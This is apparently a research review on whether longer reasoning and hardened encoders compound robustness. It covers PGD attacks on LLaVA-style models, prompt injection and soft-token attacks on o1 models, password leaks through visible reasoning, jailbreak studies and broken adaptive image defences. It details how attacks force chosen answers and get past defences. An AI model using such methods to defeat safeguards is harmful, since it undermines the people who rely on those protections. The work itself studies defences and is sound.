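In another experiment, McDonald and colleagues asked for a single word describing an object's shape, colour or texture. They used images of a red ball, a speed limit sign, an iPod and a sea urchin, which gave 12 combinations of image and question. They applied PGD to try to force a chosen wrong answer, such as "gold" for the colour of the red ball.

The defended prompt told the model to defer to the accompanying text if the image conflicted with it. A true description followed, for example that a red soccer ball sits in the grass, and the researchers repeated this sentence $K$ times. At $K=0$ there was no defence. They counted how many PGD steps the attack needed and stopped it after 100. With a budget of 64/255, the averages were:

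| Model | K=0 | K=1 | K=3 | K=5 | Extra steps, K=0 to K=5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 1.19 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.37 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 | 37.8 | 2.49 |

Delta2-LLaVA gained about 30 times as many steps as LLaVA and also had the highest ratio. The published standard errors for its first and last averages are 7.8 and 8.4. If the errors are independent, its gain of 37.8 steps has a standard error of about 11.5, so it is unlikely to be noise. FARE-LLaVA gained 1.3 steps more than LLaVA, with a standard error of about 2, so these two models are much harder to tell apart.

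The first copy of the information, together with the instruction to defer, accounted for 25.4 of Delta2-LLaVA's 37.8 extra steps. The other four copies added 12.4 steps, with a standard error of about 13. McDonald and colleagues treat the repetition as a simple way to scale up inference compute, but their experiment is better evidence for giving a robust model this information once than for repeating it.

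Adding the instruction also forced the attack on the robust model to draw a more convincing cube in place of the ball. McDonald and colleagues believe they are the first to show a defensive instruction having this effect. The evidence is a set of example images, with no measurement of how convincing the cubes are, but it suggests that the instruction changed how the attacker had to alter the picture as well as how long the attack took.

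### Smaller budgets and the 100-step limit

McDonald and colleagues ran a variant in which the question called the target an "object" instead of naming it. They ran every combination twice and added a budget of 8/255. These are the average steps at $K=0$ and $K=5$, with the ratio in brackets:

| Budget | LLaVA | FARE-LLaVA | Delta2-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64/255 | 5.2 to 8.5 (1.63) | 8.3 to 9.2 (1.11) | 13.8 to 61.1 (4.43) |
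| 16/255 | 5.7 to 8.8 (1.54) | 17.8 to 31.3 (1.76) | 98.6 to no success |
| 8/255 | 6.0 to 10.0 (1.67) | 63.0 to 86.3 (1.37) | No success at either |

Delta2-LLaVA's advantage at 64/255 is larger here than in the main experiment. But LLaVA, which has no adversarial training, now has a higher ratio than FARE-LLaVA at two of the three budgets. At 64/255, LLaVA also gains more steps than FARE-LLaVA (3.3 against 0.9). The choice of $K=5$ does not explain this, because FARE-LLaVA's ratio averaged over all five defended settings is still lower, at 1.32 against 1.65 for LLaVA. FARE-LLaVA's count did vary as the description was repeated, reaching 13.4 at $K=4$.

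The limit of 100 steps may have produced the reversal at 8/255. FARE-LLaVA's average started at 63 steps, so if failed attacks counted as 100 steps, it could grow by a factor of at most 1.59, less than the 1.67 that LLaVA achieved. Failures do seem to have been counted this way, because Delta2-LLaVA's average of 98.6 at 16/255, with a standard error of 1.4, matches one success at about step 66 and 23 failures entered as 100. FARE-LLaVA's true gain at 8/255 could therefore be much larger than the table shows.

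The limit cannot easily explain the reversal at 64/255, where FARE-LLaVA's averages are far below 100. McDonald and colleagues could reply that this budget is 32 times the one used to train FARE-LLaVA, so the attacked images are unfamiliar to both models and the hypothesis predicts little benefit for either. That would explain FARE-LLaVA's small gain, but not why the attack on LLaVA still took about two-thirds longer.

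The 100-step limit probably makes Delta2-LLaVA's gain at 64/255 look smaller than it is. Its defended runs averaged 61 steps but varied widely, so some probably reached the limit without success.

The smaller budgets also test whether instructions help more when attacked images are closer to the training data. In the main experiment, cutting the budget from 64/255 to 16/255 raised FARE-LLaVA's gain from 2.5 to 8.4 steps, which McDonald and colleagues call striking support for their hypothesis. But the ratio rose only from 1.37 to 1.45, because the smaller budget also made the undefended model harder to attack. The variant supports the hypothesis better, with FARE-LLaVA's ratio rising from 1.11 to 1.76 for the same cut.

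LLaVA shows no such trend. Its gain was 1.2 steps at 64/255 and 1.3 at 16/255 in the main experiment, and between 3.1 and 4.0 steps at all three budgets in the variant. Even perturbations of 8/255 may move images too far from the ordinary ones it trained on. Tests at 1/255 or 2/255 could show whether its gain rises at smaller budgets, as the hypothesis predicts.

### Other explanations for Delta2-LLaVA's gain

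Some of the gain might come from adding any text at all. In the random-token control described earlier, Delta2-LLaVA's count rose by 12 steps, from 15.5 at $K=0$ to 27.5 at $K=5$. That is between a quarter and a third of its gain with meaningful text, which was 37.8 steps in the main experiment and 47.3 in the variant. The comparison is rough because the control used only the shape question on the red ball.

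The control may overstate the effect of random text. The random tokens replaced the repeated description, so the prompt probably still contained the instruction to defer to the text. That instruction alone might have made Delta2-LLaVA rely less on the image. For FARE-LLaVA at 16/255, the content clearly mattered more. With random tokens, its count was slightly lower at $K=5$ than at $K=0$, while true descriptions raised its average from 17.8 to 31.3.

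A more serious problem is that the added text contains or strongly implies the answer. A model given the text "red soccer ball" can answer "red" without using the image. The experiment therefore measures how hard an attacker must work to make the image outweigh a correct statement in the prompt. A developer who had that statement would have no reason to ask the model the question.

This matters for the proposed mechanism too, because a correct statement could protect every model equally and still appear to help the robust one more. Suppose the text adds the same distance between the attacker and success on both LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA, but PGD covers that distance four times as fast on LLaVA. The attack on Delta2-LLaVA will then need four times as many extra steps as the attack on LLaVA.

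If PGD moved at a constant speed and started equally far from success on both models, the ratios would be equal, and Delta2-LLaVA's step count would have risen from 25.4 to about 30 instead of 63. But PGD often slows down as more pixels reach the limit of the budget, and then the last part of the distance takes most of the steps. It slowed in the prompt injection experiment, where the loss on undefended Delta2-LLaVA fell by only 1.1 between steps 100 and 300. The step counts alone cannot rule out such a slowdown as the reason for Delta2-LLaVA's larger increase.

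The attacker's loss is better evidence because it measures the distance directly. The instruction raised this loss by 7.7 for Delta2-LLaVA and lowered it by 3.5 for LLaVA, which would not happen if it protected both models equally. But this result comes from a single image and depends on the pre-filled description.

Adversarial training may also have changed how much the models rely on images. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compared several ways of hardening image encoders and found that established methods, including FARE, averaged only 49% to 56% accuracy on ordinary images. The study's own method, which aims to preserve that accuracy, averaged 64% to 67%. A model that is less accurate on images might rely more on text, even when no one is attacking it.

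This cannot be the whole explanation. In McDonald and colleagues' separate test on clean photographs, FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA were about equally accurate, at 61.5% and 62.0%, compared with 69.5% for LLaVA. Yet Delta2-LLaVA gained far more from the text at 64/255. Delta2-LLaVA might still have learned to favour text when its developers trained the whole model under attack. Researchers could check by giving all three models false descriptions of unattacked images and counting how often each model's answers follow the text.

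Even if Delta2-LLaVA's robustness is the cause, the experiments provide little evidence about how secure it becomes. An attacker who needs 63 steps instead of 25 has to compute only a few dozen more gradients, which is a small obstacle. The average of 63 also means that many attacks succeeded within 100 steps. The prompt injection experiment provides better evidence about security. Delta2-LLaVA's loss with the instruction was 21.2 at step 100 and 21.1 at step 300, so the last 200 steps of that particular attack barely reduced it.

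With a budget of 64/255, the attacker can change each pixel by up to a quarter of its full range, enough to redraw a ball as something like a cube. "Cube" may then be a fair description of the picture, and the instruction protects the model by making it rely on the prompt instead. This is useful if the developer wrote the prompt and knows it to be true, but it is a weakness if an attacker can write the prompt.

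No independent group appears to have repeated these white-box experiments. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested smaller models, and suggest adversarially training or fine-tuning frontier models to see whether the effect holds there. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* found that more computation can increase the risk when attackers can see a model's intermediate reasoning. McDonald and colleagues reply that they obtained large gains with little extra computation, and that a longer prompt does not give the attacker more reasoning to read.

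## Longer reasoning under text and image attacks

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer reasoning helped two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist many text attacks. It helped a related model much less against adversarial images. Making a model's image encoder more robust seems to restore the benefit, probably because the encoder then preserves what is in the picture rather than because reasoning has become better at resisting attacks.

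### Text attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini

Zaremba and colleagues requested different levels of reasoning effort and measured how much computation the models used. In many of their tests, the prompt gave the model an arithmetic or harder mathematics problem and told it to ignore the text between certain tags, which the attacker wrote. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7, so it was always clear whether an attack had succeeded.

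One attack filled the tagged span with worked examples that ended in the attacker's answer. More examples made the attack more successful, but for any fixed number of examples, its success fell towards zero as reasoning increased. When the attacker's goal was to have the answer multiplied by 7, success first rose with more reasoning and then fell. The researchers believe it started low because a model with very little computation could not follow the attacker's pattern.

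More reasoning also lowered the success rate of an attacking language model that read the result of each attempt and tried again, up to 25 times. In a browsing test, the researchers took a web page that contained the answer to a question and added instructions to output "COMPROMISED". More reasoning cut this attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

The strongest text attack used *soft tokens*, arbitrary lists of numbers that replace those representing real tokens. An attacker with white-box access can optimise them by gradient descent. A handful of unrestricted soft tokens succeeded almost every time. When the researchers limited the size of the numbers, longer reasoning helped, but an attacker with enough tokens still did well at every level of reasoning tested. In one example with a single unrestricted token, o1 solved the problem correctly, noted that it should ignore the tagged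 text, and then answered 42. Longer reasoning is little use if the attack can fix the final answer regardless of the reasoning before it.

Longer reasoning also made little difference when the attacker could reword a request for harmful content. The attacking model usually began by removing the harmful intent, for example by asking a general question about privacy tools. The grader compared the reply with the original request, so it could count a violation even where OpenAI's policy allowed an answer to the reworded one. The flat result may therefore reflect the grading more than the models. On a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks and 60 prohibited requests, robustness rose almost steadily as reasoning increased.

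Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between took 15.6 to 16.8 attempts with no upward trend. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. That comparison slightly favours longer reasoning because the two levels faced different sets of prompts. Each faced 80, of which 60 were the same. The other 20 tried at the lowest level had already beaten the highest, while the other 20 tried at the highest had already beaten the lowest.

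An attacker may be able to undo the defence by making the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this to o1-mini, though o1-preview mostly resisted it. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often when the model reasoned for unusually long (the 5% of cases where it used the most computation) than in the median case. The researchers suspect the model was stuck in unproductive loops, but those cases may also have been harder to begin with.

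These experiments give no answer on compounding, because they never compare a hardened model with an unhardened copy of it.

### The exception for images

Attack-Bard is a set of 200 photographs altered to fool Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The alterations were computed on a group of other models, with a budget of 16/255, and were expected to transfer to Bard. They also fooled o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, with a success rate of 46%. At the highest level of reasoning shown, the rate was still 39%.

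If the test used all 200 images, reasoning corrected 14 more answers than it made wrong. Zaremba and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a successful attack, so both rates include mistakes the attack didn't cause. But those mistakes cannot explain all the remaining failures, because o1-v did far better on the original photographs.

Nobody had adapted these images to o1-v, so the image attack was fixed. Reasoning helped less against it than against text attacks that were refined using the model's replies.

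### Chain of thought on attacked photographs

McDonald and colleagues used the same 200 images for the chain-of-thought test described earlier. Here is the accuracy in per cent of the three LLaVA-style models and the two large models without adversarial training, with each gain converted into images:

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Gain in images | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning | Gain in images |
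|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5 | 82.0 | 25 | 38.0 | 44.5 | 13 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5 | 71.0 | 19 | 56.0 | 65.5 | 19 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0 | 72.5 | 21 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 10 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 | 67.5 | 21 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 10 |

On attacked images, Delta2-LLaVA's gain was nine images larger than LLaVA's, which is less than the standard error of that difference. FARE-LLaVA's gain was six images larger than LLaVA's, and the published p-values imply a standard error of about nine images for that difference.

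Here also, whether reasoning appears to compound with the base model's robustness depends on the scale used. Reasoning multiplied accuracy on attacked images by 1.17 for LLaVA, 1.17 for FARE-LLaVA and 1.18 for Delta2-LLaVA, so the accuracy ratios show no compounding. However, it reduced errors by factors of 1.12, 1.28 and 1.41 respectively, with larger reductions for the more robust models.

The comparison with clean images is more persuasive because it measures how much of reasoning's usual benefit each model keeps under attack. The three unhardened models gained 9 to 12 fewer images from longer reasoning under attack than they did on clean images. FARE-LLaVA gained the same number in both conditions, and Delta2-LLaVA gained one more under attack. On average, attack reduced the benefit by about 11 more images for the unhardened models than for the hardened ones. If the errors are independent,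 the standard error of this difference is roughly 8 images, so the pattern is suggestive but these data do not establish an interaction.

Reasoning did not reduce the number of correct answers lost to the attack in any of the five models. LLaVA lost 63 correct answers without reasoning and 75 with it. The loss also grew for both large models. It stayed at 11 for FARE-LLaVA, and Delta2-LLaVA had no loss to reduce.

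### Hardening the encoder of a reasoning model

The LLaVA-style models had no training in long reasoning, so McDonald and colleagues repeated the test with InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. They made a second version by fine-tuning its image encoder with the method used for FARE-LLaVA. This method trains the encoder to represent an attacked image in nearly the same way as the original. A second loss term keeps the representations of ordinary images from drifting.

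The researchers controlled the length of reasoning with *budget forcing*, which cuts a model's reasoning short or makes it continue so that it reaches a set number of tokens. The model then had to choose one of 163 labels immediately, without reasoning further. On attacked images, thousands of extra tokens improved accuracy little or not at all with the original encoder, but significantly with the hardened one.

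This is a cleaner comparison than the one between LLaVA-style models, because both versions use the same language model and started from the same encoder. The researchers averaged 30 runs per setting, which reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the uncertainty from using only 200 images. They report no direct test of the difference between the two gains. Their main hardened model was a checkpoint from halfway through one training run. If they chose it because reasoning helped it most, its gain is larger than a developer should expect.

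McDonald and colleagues also tried other training budgets, and one result fits their hypothesis less well. Models trained with a budget of 4/255 had higher base robustness, measured as accuracy on attacked images with a single reasoning token, but gained less from reasoning than models trained with larger budgets. In the training logs, small budgets led the encoder to reduce the adversarial part of the loss at the expense of the part that protects ordinary accuracy. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training may already have captured most of the gain available from reasoning, which would make the two substitutes.

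The curves may also be flatter because hardening removed details that reasoning needs, since the models trained with small budgets were less accurate on clean images too. Measuring how much reasoning helps each model on clean images would separate the two explanations, but the published ablation gives clean accuracy only for one reasoning token. A normal gain would support substitution, while a small one would suggest that the encoder had lost useful detail.

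The training budgets also differ less than they appear to. The training attack took two steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel by at most 4/255 from its starting value. If it had started from the original image, every budget above 4/255 would have given the same attack. The larger budgets presumably mattered because the attack started from random noise, so the models whose reasoning curves rose most may have trained on noisier images rather than stronger attacks.

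The InternVL results suggest that some hardening makes reasoning more helpful, but not that the benefit keeps growing as the base model becomes more robust. They do not refute the hypothesis, which is about how well the training data reflect the attacked images. Training images perturbed with a budget of 12/255 may resemble those in a 16/255 attack more closely than images perturbed with 4/255 do, even if training on them leaves the model less robust before it starts to reason.

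### Whether the image's content survives

A simpler explanation is that reasoning helps under attack for the same reason it helps a model classify ordinary photographs, perhaps because it makes the model check details before it chooses. An attack can destroy those details if the encoder is unhardened, but a hardened encoder preserves them, so reasoning gives its usual benefit.

The language model receives only what the encoder passes on. Let $Y$ be the correct label, $Z$ the encoder's output and $R$ the reasoning. Information theory then gives a limit, the data processing inequality:

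$$I(Y;R)\le I(Y;Z),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No amount of reasoning can add information about the label that the encoder has lost. The inequality does not guarantee that reasoning will find everything that remains, since the attack may leave the right details in place and add misleading ones.

This explanation implies a rough prediction for the chain-of-thought experiment. Suppose the content survives in a share $q$ of attacked images, and reasoning gives its normal benefit on those and none on the rest. The gain from reasoning on attacked images should then be $q$ times the gain on clean ones. Dividing the model's accuracy on attacked images by its accuracy on clean images, both without reasoning, gives an estimate of $q$.

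| Model | Estimated $q$ | Gain on clean images | Predicted gain under attack | Observed gain under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.55 | 25 | 14 | 13 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 0.91 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 1.00 | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 0.43 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 0.23 | 21 | 5 | 10 |

The predictions are close for the three LLaVA-style models and less accurate for the large ones, but chance could easily account for all the differences. The estimate of $q$ is crude, because a model can answer correctly from a damaged representation or wrongly from an intact one. Even so, this simple rule explains the results about as well as can be expected with 200 images.

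McDonald and colleagues also tested what reasoning can do with a damaged representation. They asked each LLaVA-style model to describe the attacked images, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a text and image model made by Anthropic, to choose a label from the descriptions alone. Claude used either low reasoning effort or a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens.

One image showed an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" at both low and high effort. FARE-LLaVA described a black duck, and Claude chose "drake" both times. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck. From this description, Claude chose "redshank" at low effort and "American coot" at high effort.

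Over the whole set, extra reasoning did not help Claude when it relied on LLaVA's descriptions, because they had lost the information it needed. The attack cannot have stopped Claude from following instructions, since Claude never received the attacked pixels. When a robust model provided the description, Claude with low effort was more accurate than o1-v with maximum reasoning.

The experiment supports the preserved-content explanation, but a one-sentence description leaves out much of what an encoder passes on. LLaVA might therefore still represent some of the coot's features without mentioning them. Asking several specific questions about each attacked image, such as what colour the bird's beak is, would better measure what survives the attack.

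This explanation fits McDonald and colleagues' own suggestion that a model may need a good representation before it can meet a security specification. But they also hypothesise that reasoning helps the model obey the specification, which in these tests was an implicit instruction to disregard small perturbations. If so, reasoning should have narrowed the gap between clean and attacked accuracy in a model that was only partly robust. It did not for FARE-LLaVA, although a gap of 11 images left little room to detect an improvement.

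Even under the preserved-content explanation, developers have reason to combine longer reasoning with a hardened encoder. Reasoning helps less when an attack has destroyed the image's content, and hardening the encoder can restore that benefit. But the benefit would be roughly what reasoning brings on ordinary images, rather than a separate layer of protection against attacks.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

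The OpenAI experiments measured only the final answers. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* examines robustness when the reasoning counts as well. It uses budget forcing to give 12 open models budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, and tests them against three sets of fixed attacks.

Longer reasoning generally helped against prompt injection when the researchers scored only the final answer. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Its robustness in keeping a password secret also rose, from about 60% to 80%. The prompts in both tests told the model explicitly what to ignore or protect. Longer reasoning made little difference on direct requests for harmful content, which came with no such instruction. The researchers suggest that these requests are too ambiguous for longer reasoning to resolve.

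The results reversed when the researchers scored the reasoning itself and counted any appearance of the forbidden content as a failure. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Its robustness to password extraction fell by roughly 60%, and robustness on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

The reason is that each additional token is another opportunity to write something forbidden. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of doing so, given what came before, the chance that it happens within $L$ tokens is at least

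$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the password, the chance of a leak is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. Later tokens cannot erase a leak, so a model may reach a safe answer after already revealing the password in its reasoning.

Some of this reversal follows from the scoring rule, because a longer version of the same reasoning contains everything in the shorter one. The main finding is the size of the fall, and how much it matters depends on the attack. Revealing a password in visible reasoning does the same harm as revealing it in the answer, and the same may be true of dangerous instructions. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the final output or make the model act, so a stray phrase in the reasoning may do no harm.

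Hiding the reasoning does not always solve the problem. The researchers had models simulate calling external tools while reasoning, and counted unsafe calls. Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Because the tool calls were simulated, tests on systems with real tools would be more informative. In a separate competition, people extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in under 8,000 attempts.

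Two of the 12 models, STAR1-14B and STAR1-32B, are versions of R1-Qwen-14B and R1-Qwen-32B with extra safety training. Comparing each with its original could show whether that training changes the benefit of reasoning. The paper plots the models' results but draws no conclusion about this. Safety training also differs from training against prompt injection.

### Text-only models with different base robustness

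No published experiment appears to vary adversarial training and reasoning length together in text-only models. Several studies from 2026 test parts of the question.

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, measured whether models carry out instructions hidden in a document and whether they process that text correctly as data. A translator, for example, should translate a hidden command, not obey it or leave it out. On average, low, medium and high reasoning raised the share of injections that models resisted by 6.3, 9.1 and 12.6 points. How often models left the text out barely changed, so ignoring more of the document does not explain the gain.

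The GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3 Flash improved most steadily with longer reasoning. Two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, started out resisting more injections but improved less consistently, and low reasoning made them worse. In percentage points, reasoning looks more like a substitute for base robustness than something that compounds it. But Opus started at 85.2% and could gain at most 14.8 points, while Gemini 3 Flash started at 63.4% and had more room to improve. The models also differ in much more than base robustness, and the attacker did not adapt to any of them.

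Reasoning can make a model less safe. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tests two models with thinking mode on and off. Under jailbreak attacks, thinking lowered the share of safe replies from 75.6% to 52.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 84.3% to 42.1% for Pangu-Embedded-7B. If thinking is meant as a defence, it interfered with the models' existing robustness, and the loss was larger for Pangu, which was more robust without it. Thinking also lowered Pangu's share of safe replies to harmful requests with no jailbreak, from 99.8% to 75.0%, so much of its loss was unrelated to the attacks.

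Extra reasoning did help when models had to piece together a harmful aim from information scattered through a long text. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), raising the reasoning effort from low to medium to high increased the share of safe responses from 27.0% to 64.6% to 80.4%. Reasoning was clearly useful here, since a model cannot refuse a harmful aim it has not recognised. Simple harmful requests leave less to work out, which may be why extra reasoning did so little for the 12 open models.

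What a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. *RAPO* (2026) reports that models refused jailbreaks more often when they devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety, and that this share fell as attacks became more complex. Safety training might change how a model uses its reasoning tokens, so a test that varies only the number of tokens could miss the effect of that training.

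A defence designed for ordinary models may also fail on reasoning models. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models against users who repeatedly pressed them to change correct answers. Most were more robust than ordinary instruction-trained models. But a defence based on the model's confidence in its earlier answers failed on the reasoning models, though it works on ordinary ones. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence produced by long reasoning. The stronger base models gained less from the defence, but not because they already had the protection it offers.

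Methods for hardening text models came from work on models that do not reason, which is part of the difficulty. According to *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), the developers of SecAlign, a training method against prompt injection, left reasoning models to future work.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5-Mini-R, a version trained to obey trusted instructions when less trusted text conflicts with them. During training, another model kept searching for attacks that worked against the current version. GPT-5-Mini-R withstood 88.2% of adaptive attacks by human testers, compared with 63.8% for the original. Running both models at several reasoning lengths, with a new search for attacks at each length, would show whether reasoning protects the hardened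 model more. Using text would also allow a better test of the preserved-content explanation, because both models would receive the same words, without an image encoder that could lose their content.

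## Nine adaptive defences tested on image classifiers

For image classifiers, researchers have run much of the comparison that is missing for text-only reasoning models. Croce and colleagues re-attacked nine adaptive test-time defences, which optimise the input or the model for each query, and compared each with its base model. None of the five robust base models became more robust when the defence was added, and four became less robust. Papers on newer defences for CLIP report much larger gains, but mostly against attackers who do not know the defence exists.

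### Claimed and re-measured accuracy

The tests used CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, except that closed-loop control was tested at 2/255, where its designers had their best result. The attacker knew everything about the defence except its random draws. The main attack was APGD, a refined version of PGD, combined where necessary with the identity substitute and the averaging over randomness described earlier. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the designers' own figures under "Claimed".

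| Defence | What it does at inference | Base model | Claimed | Re-measured | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the first answer | 66.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 | 0.0 |
| Hedge Defense | Raises the loss for all classes at once | 63.0 | 65.7 | 61.0 | −2.0 |
| Contrastive purification | Makes altered views of the image agree | 59.4 | 63.8 | 58.4 | −1.0 |
| SODEF | Passes features through a layer built to settle at stable points | 53.9 | 57.8 | 52.2 | −1.7 |
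| AID-purifier | Makes the image look clean to a detector | 49.3 | 52.7 | 43.8 | −5.5 |
| ATLD+ | Takes one step towards looking clean to a detector | 7.7 | 65.1 | 12.6 | +4.9 |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects the signals between layers | 0.0 | 50.0 | 5.6 | +5.6 |
| Self-supervised purification | Makes two altered copies get the same answer | 0.0 | 51.0 | 3.7 | +3.7 |
| Adaptive denoising | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 0.0 | 69.7 | 33.7 | +33.7 |

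All four fragile base models gained and none of the robust ones did, which may be a sign of substitution. But no defence appears in both groups, so the defences themselves may account for the difference. Three of the fragile models also started at 0%, so a defence could not make them worse. A purifier that corrects some predictions and spoils others can only help such a model, but it may harm a robust one.

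Adaptive denoising is the only defence with a large gain, and later purifiers use diffusion models for the same job. Adaptive denoising's robust accuracy of 33.7% is still lower than that of any of the hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers without a defence. With the defences, classifying an image took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the base model alone.

The claims failed for different reasons. The paper on closed-loop control had argued that adaptive attacks on the defence were infeasible. Croce and colleagues tried to reproduce its claimed 50% robust accuracy using attacks built against the classifier without the defence, and got only 34.5%. When they followed the gradient through the defence's final pass, accuracy fell to 9.5%, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%. Against self-supervised purification, they averaged the gradients over the intermediate images that the purifier produces, so that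 the attack pushed every stage towards a wrong answer.

ATLD+ shows that testers can also misjudge the base model. Its base model scored 65.4% against a 100-step attack, which would have placed it among the robust models, but only 7.7% against APGD.

Another error came from a default setting in AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. When AutoAttack fails to fool a model, it returns the original image, so a tester who transfers its output to the defended model is testing many unaltered images. SODEF scored 60.9% on AutoAttack's output but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred the changes that most increased the base model's loss, whether or not they had fooled it.

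This error is worse for robust base models, because more attacks on them fail and return clean images. It especially hides interference, since the images that the base model could handle reach the defence unaltered. The SODEF paper reported gains of 4.1 points on a base model at 53.7% and 4.7 points on one at 66.6%, which looks like slight compounding. In the re-evaluation, these gains became losses of 1.7 and 2.4 points.

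### Hedge Defense on three base models

Hedge Defense was the only one of the nine that Croce and colleagues tested on three hardened base models with the same dataset and budget. Before classifying an image $x$, it searches for a change $\delta$ that raises the sum of the losses for all $K$ classes:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(f(x+\delta),k)$$

The defence is based on the idea that wrong answers come with stronger gradients than right ones. Those gradients should dominate the sum, so that the search undermines wrong answers and leaves most right ones alone. The tests mainly reused attacks made against the undefended classifier, and showed gains of 2 to 4 points.

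Croce and colleagues also attacked the defence directly. To reduce computation, they built the attacks against a version with 5 steps instead of 20, averaging the gradient over its random starts, and then tested the attacked images on the full version. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the defence classified it correctly under both this attack and the one transferred from the base model.

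| Base model alone | With defence, transferred attack | With defence, worst of both attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 63.0 | 65.9 (+2.9) | 61.0 (−2.0) |
| 59.2 | 65.5 (+6.3) | 59.2 (0.0) |
| 45.0 | 54.1 (+9.1) | 45.2 (+0.2) |

The defence seems to help weaker models more under the transferred attack, but almost all of this pattern disappears under the stronger attack. The defence's apparent ability to substitute for base robustness therefore came from the evaluation. The choice of measurement scale doesn't explain it, because under the transferred attack the odds of a correct answer also rise more on the weaker models, by factors of 1.14, 1.31 and 1.44.

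The remaining spread is 2.2 percentage points, or 22 images in 1,000. This is too small to support a general claim about robustness, especially since the least robust model was also a smaller network.

The defence helps the weaker models more against transferred attacks, probably partly because they have more wrong answers for it to change. The attack fooled the weakest model on 55% of images and the strongest on 37%. But the net gain was also smaller as a share of those errors on the strongest model, at about 8%, compared with 15% to 17% on the other two. Perhaps an image has to resemble the wrong class more closely to fool a very robust model, so another small change is less likely to restore the right answer.

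The defence may weaken a hardened model by moving images too far. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 and the defence by another 8/255, so the classifier may receive an image up to 16/255 from the original. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 gives no protection at that distance. An attacker who knows the defence can look for images that the defence will move towards a misclassification.

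### AID-purifier and the anti-adversary method

AID-purifier uses a second network, a discriminator, trained to tell attacked images from clean ones using the base model's internal signals. The defence changes the image in about ten steps so that the discriminator rates it as less likely to have been attacked, then classifies the result. Croce and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

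| Dataset | Budget | Base model alone | With defence, transferred attack | With defence, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 49.3 | 56.0 (+6.7) | 43.8 (−5.5) |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 23.3 | 32.3 (+9.0) | 18.2 (−5.1) |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 10.5 | 62.0 (+51.5) | 29.1 (+18.6) |

The defence interferes with the classifier on the first two datasets. An attacker can probably find images for which making the discriminator less likely to flag them as adversarial also moves the classifier towards a wrong answer.

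The SVHN result could be a case of substitution, because the base model was weak and the defence added 18.6 points. A longer attack reduced the defended accuracy to 25.0%, still a gain of 14.5 points. But the dataset and budget changed along with the base model's robustness, and the CIFAR-100 model lost almost as much accuracy as the CIFAR-10 one despite being much less robust.

Some of the SVHN gain may be unrelated to attacks. AID-purifier's designers reported that it raised accuracy on clean SVHN images by 22 points, so it seems to have compensated for a poor classifier. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can produce an SVHN model with more than 40% robust accuracy, so a developer would do better to retrain the model than to purify its inputs.

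With the anti-adversary method, a defended system should make the same mistakes as its base model, whichever model that is. The method changes the image to make the classifier more confident in its first answer, even if that answer is wrong. As long as its steps work as intended, they never change the label.

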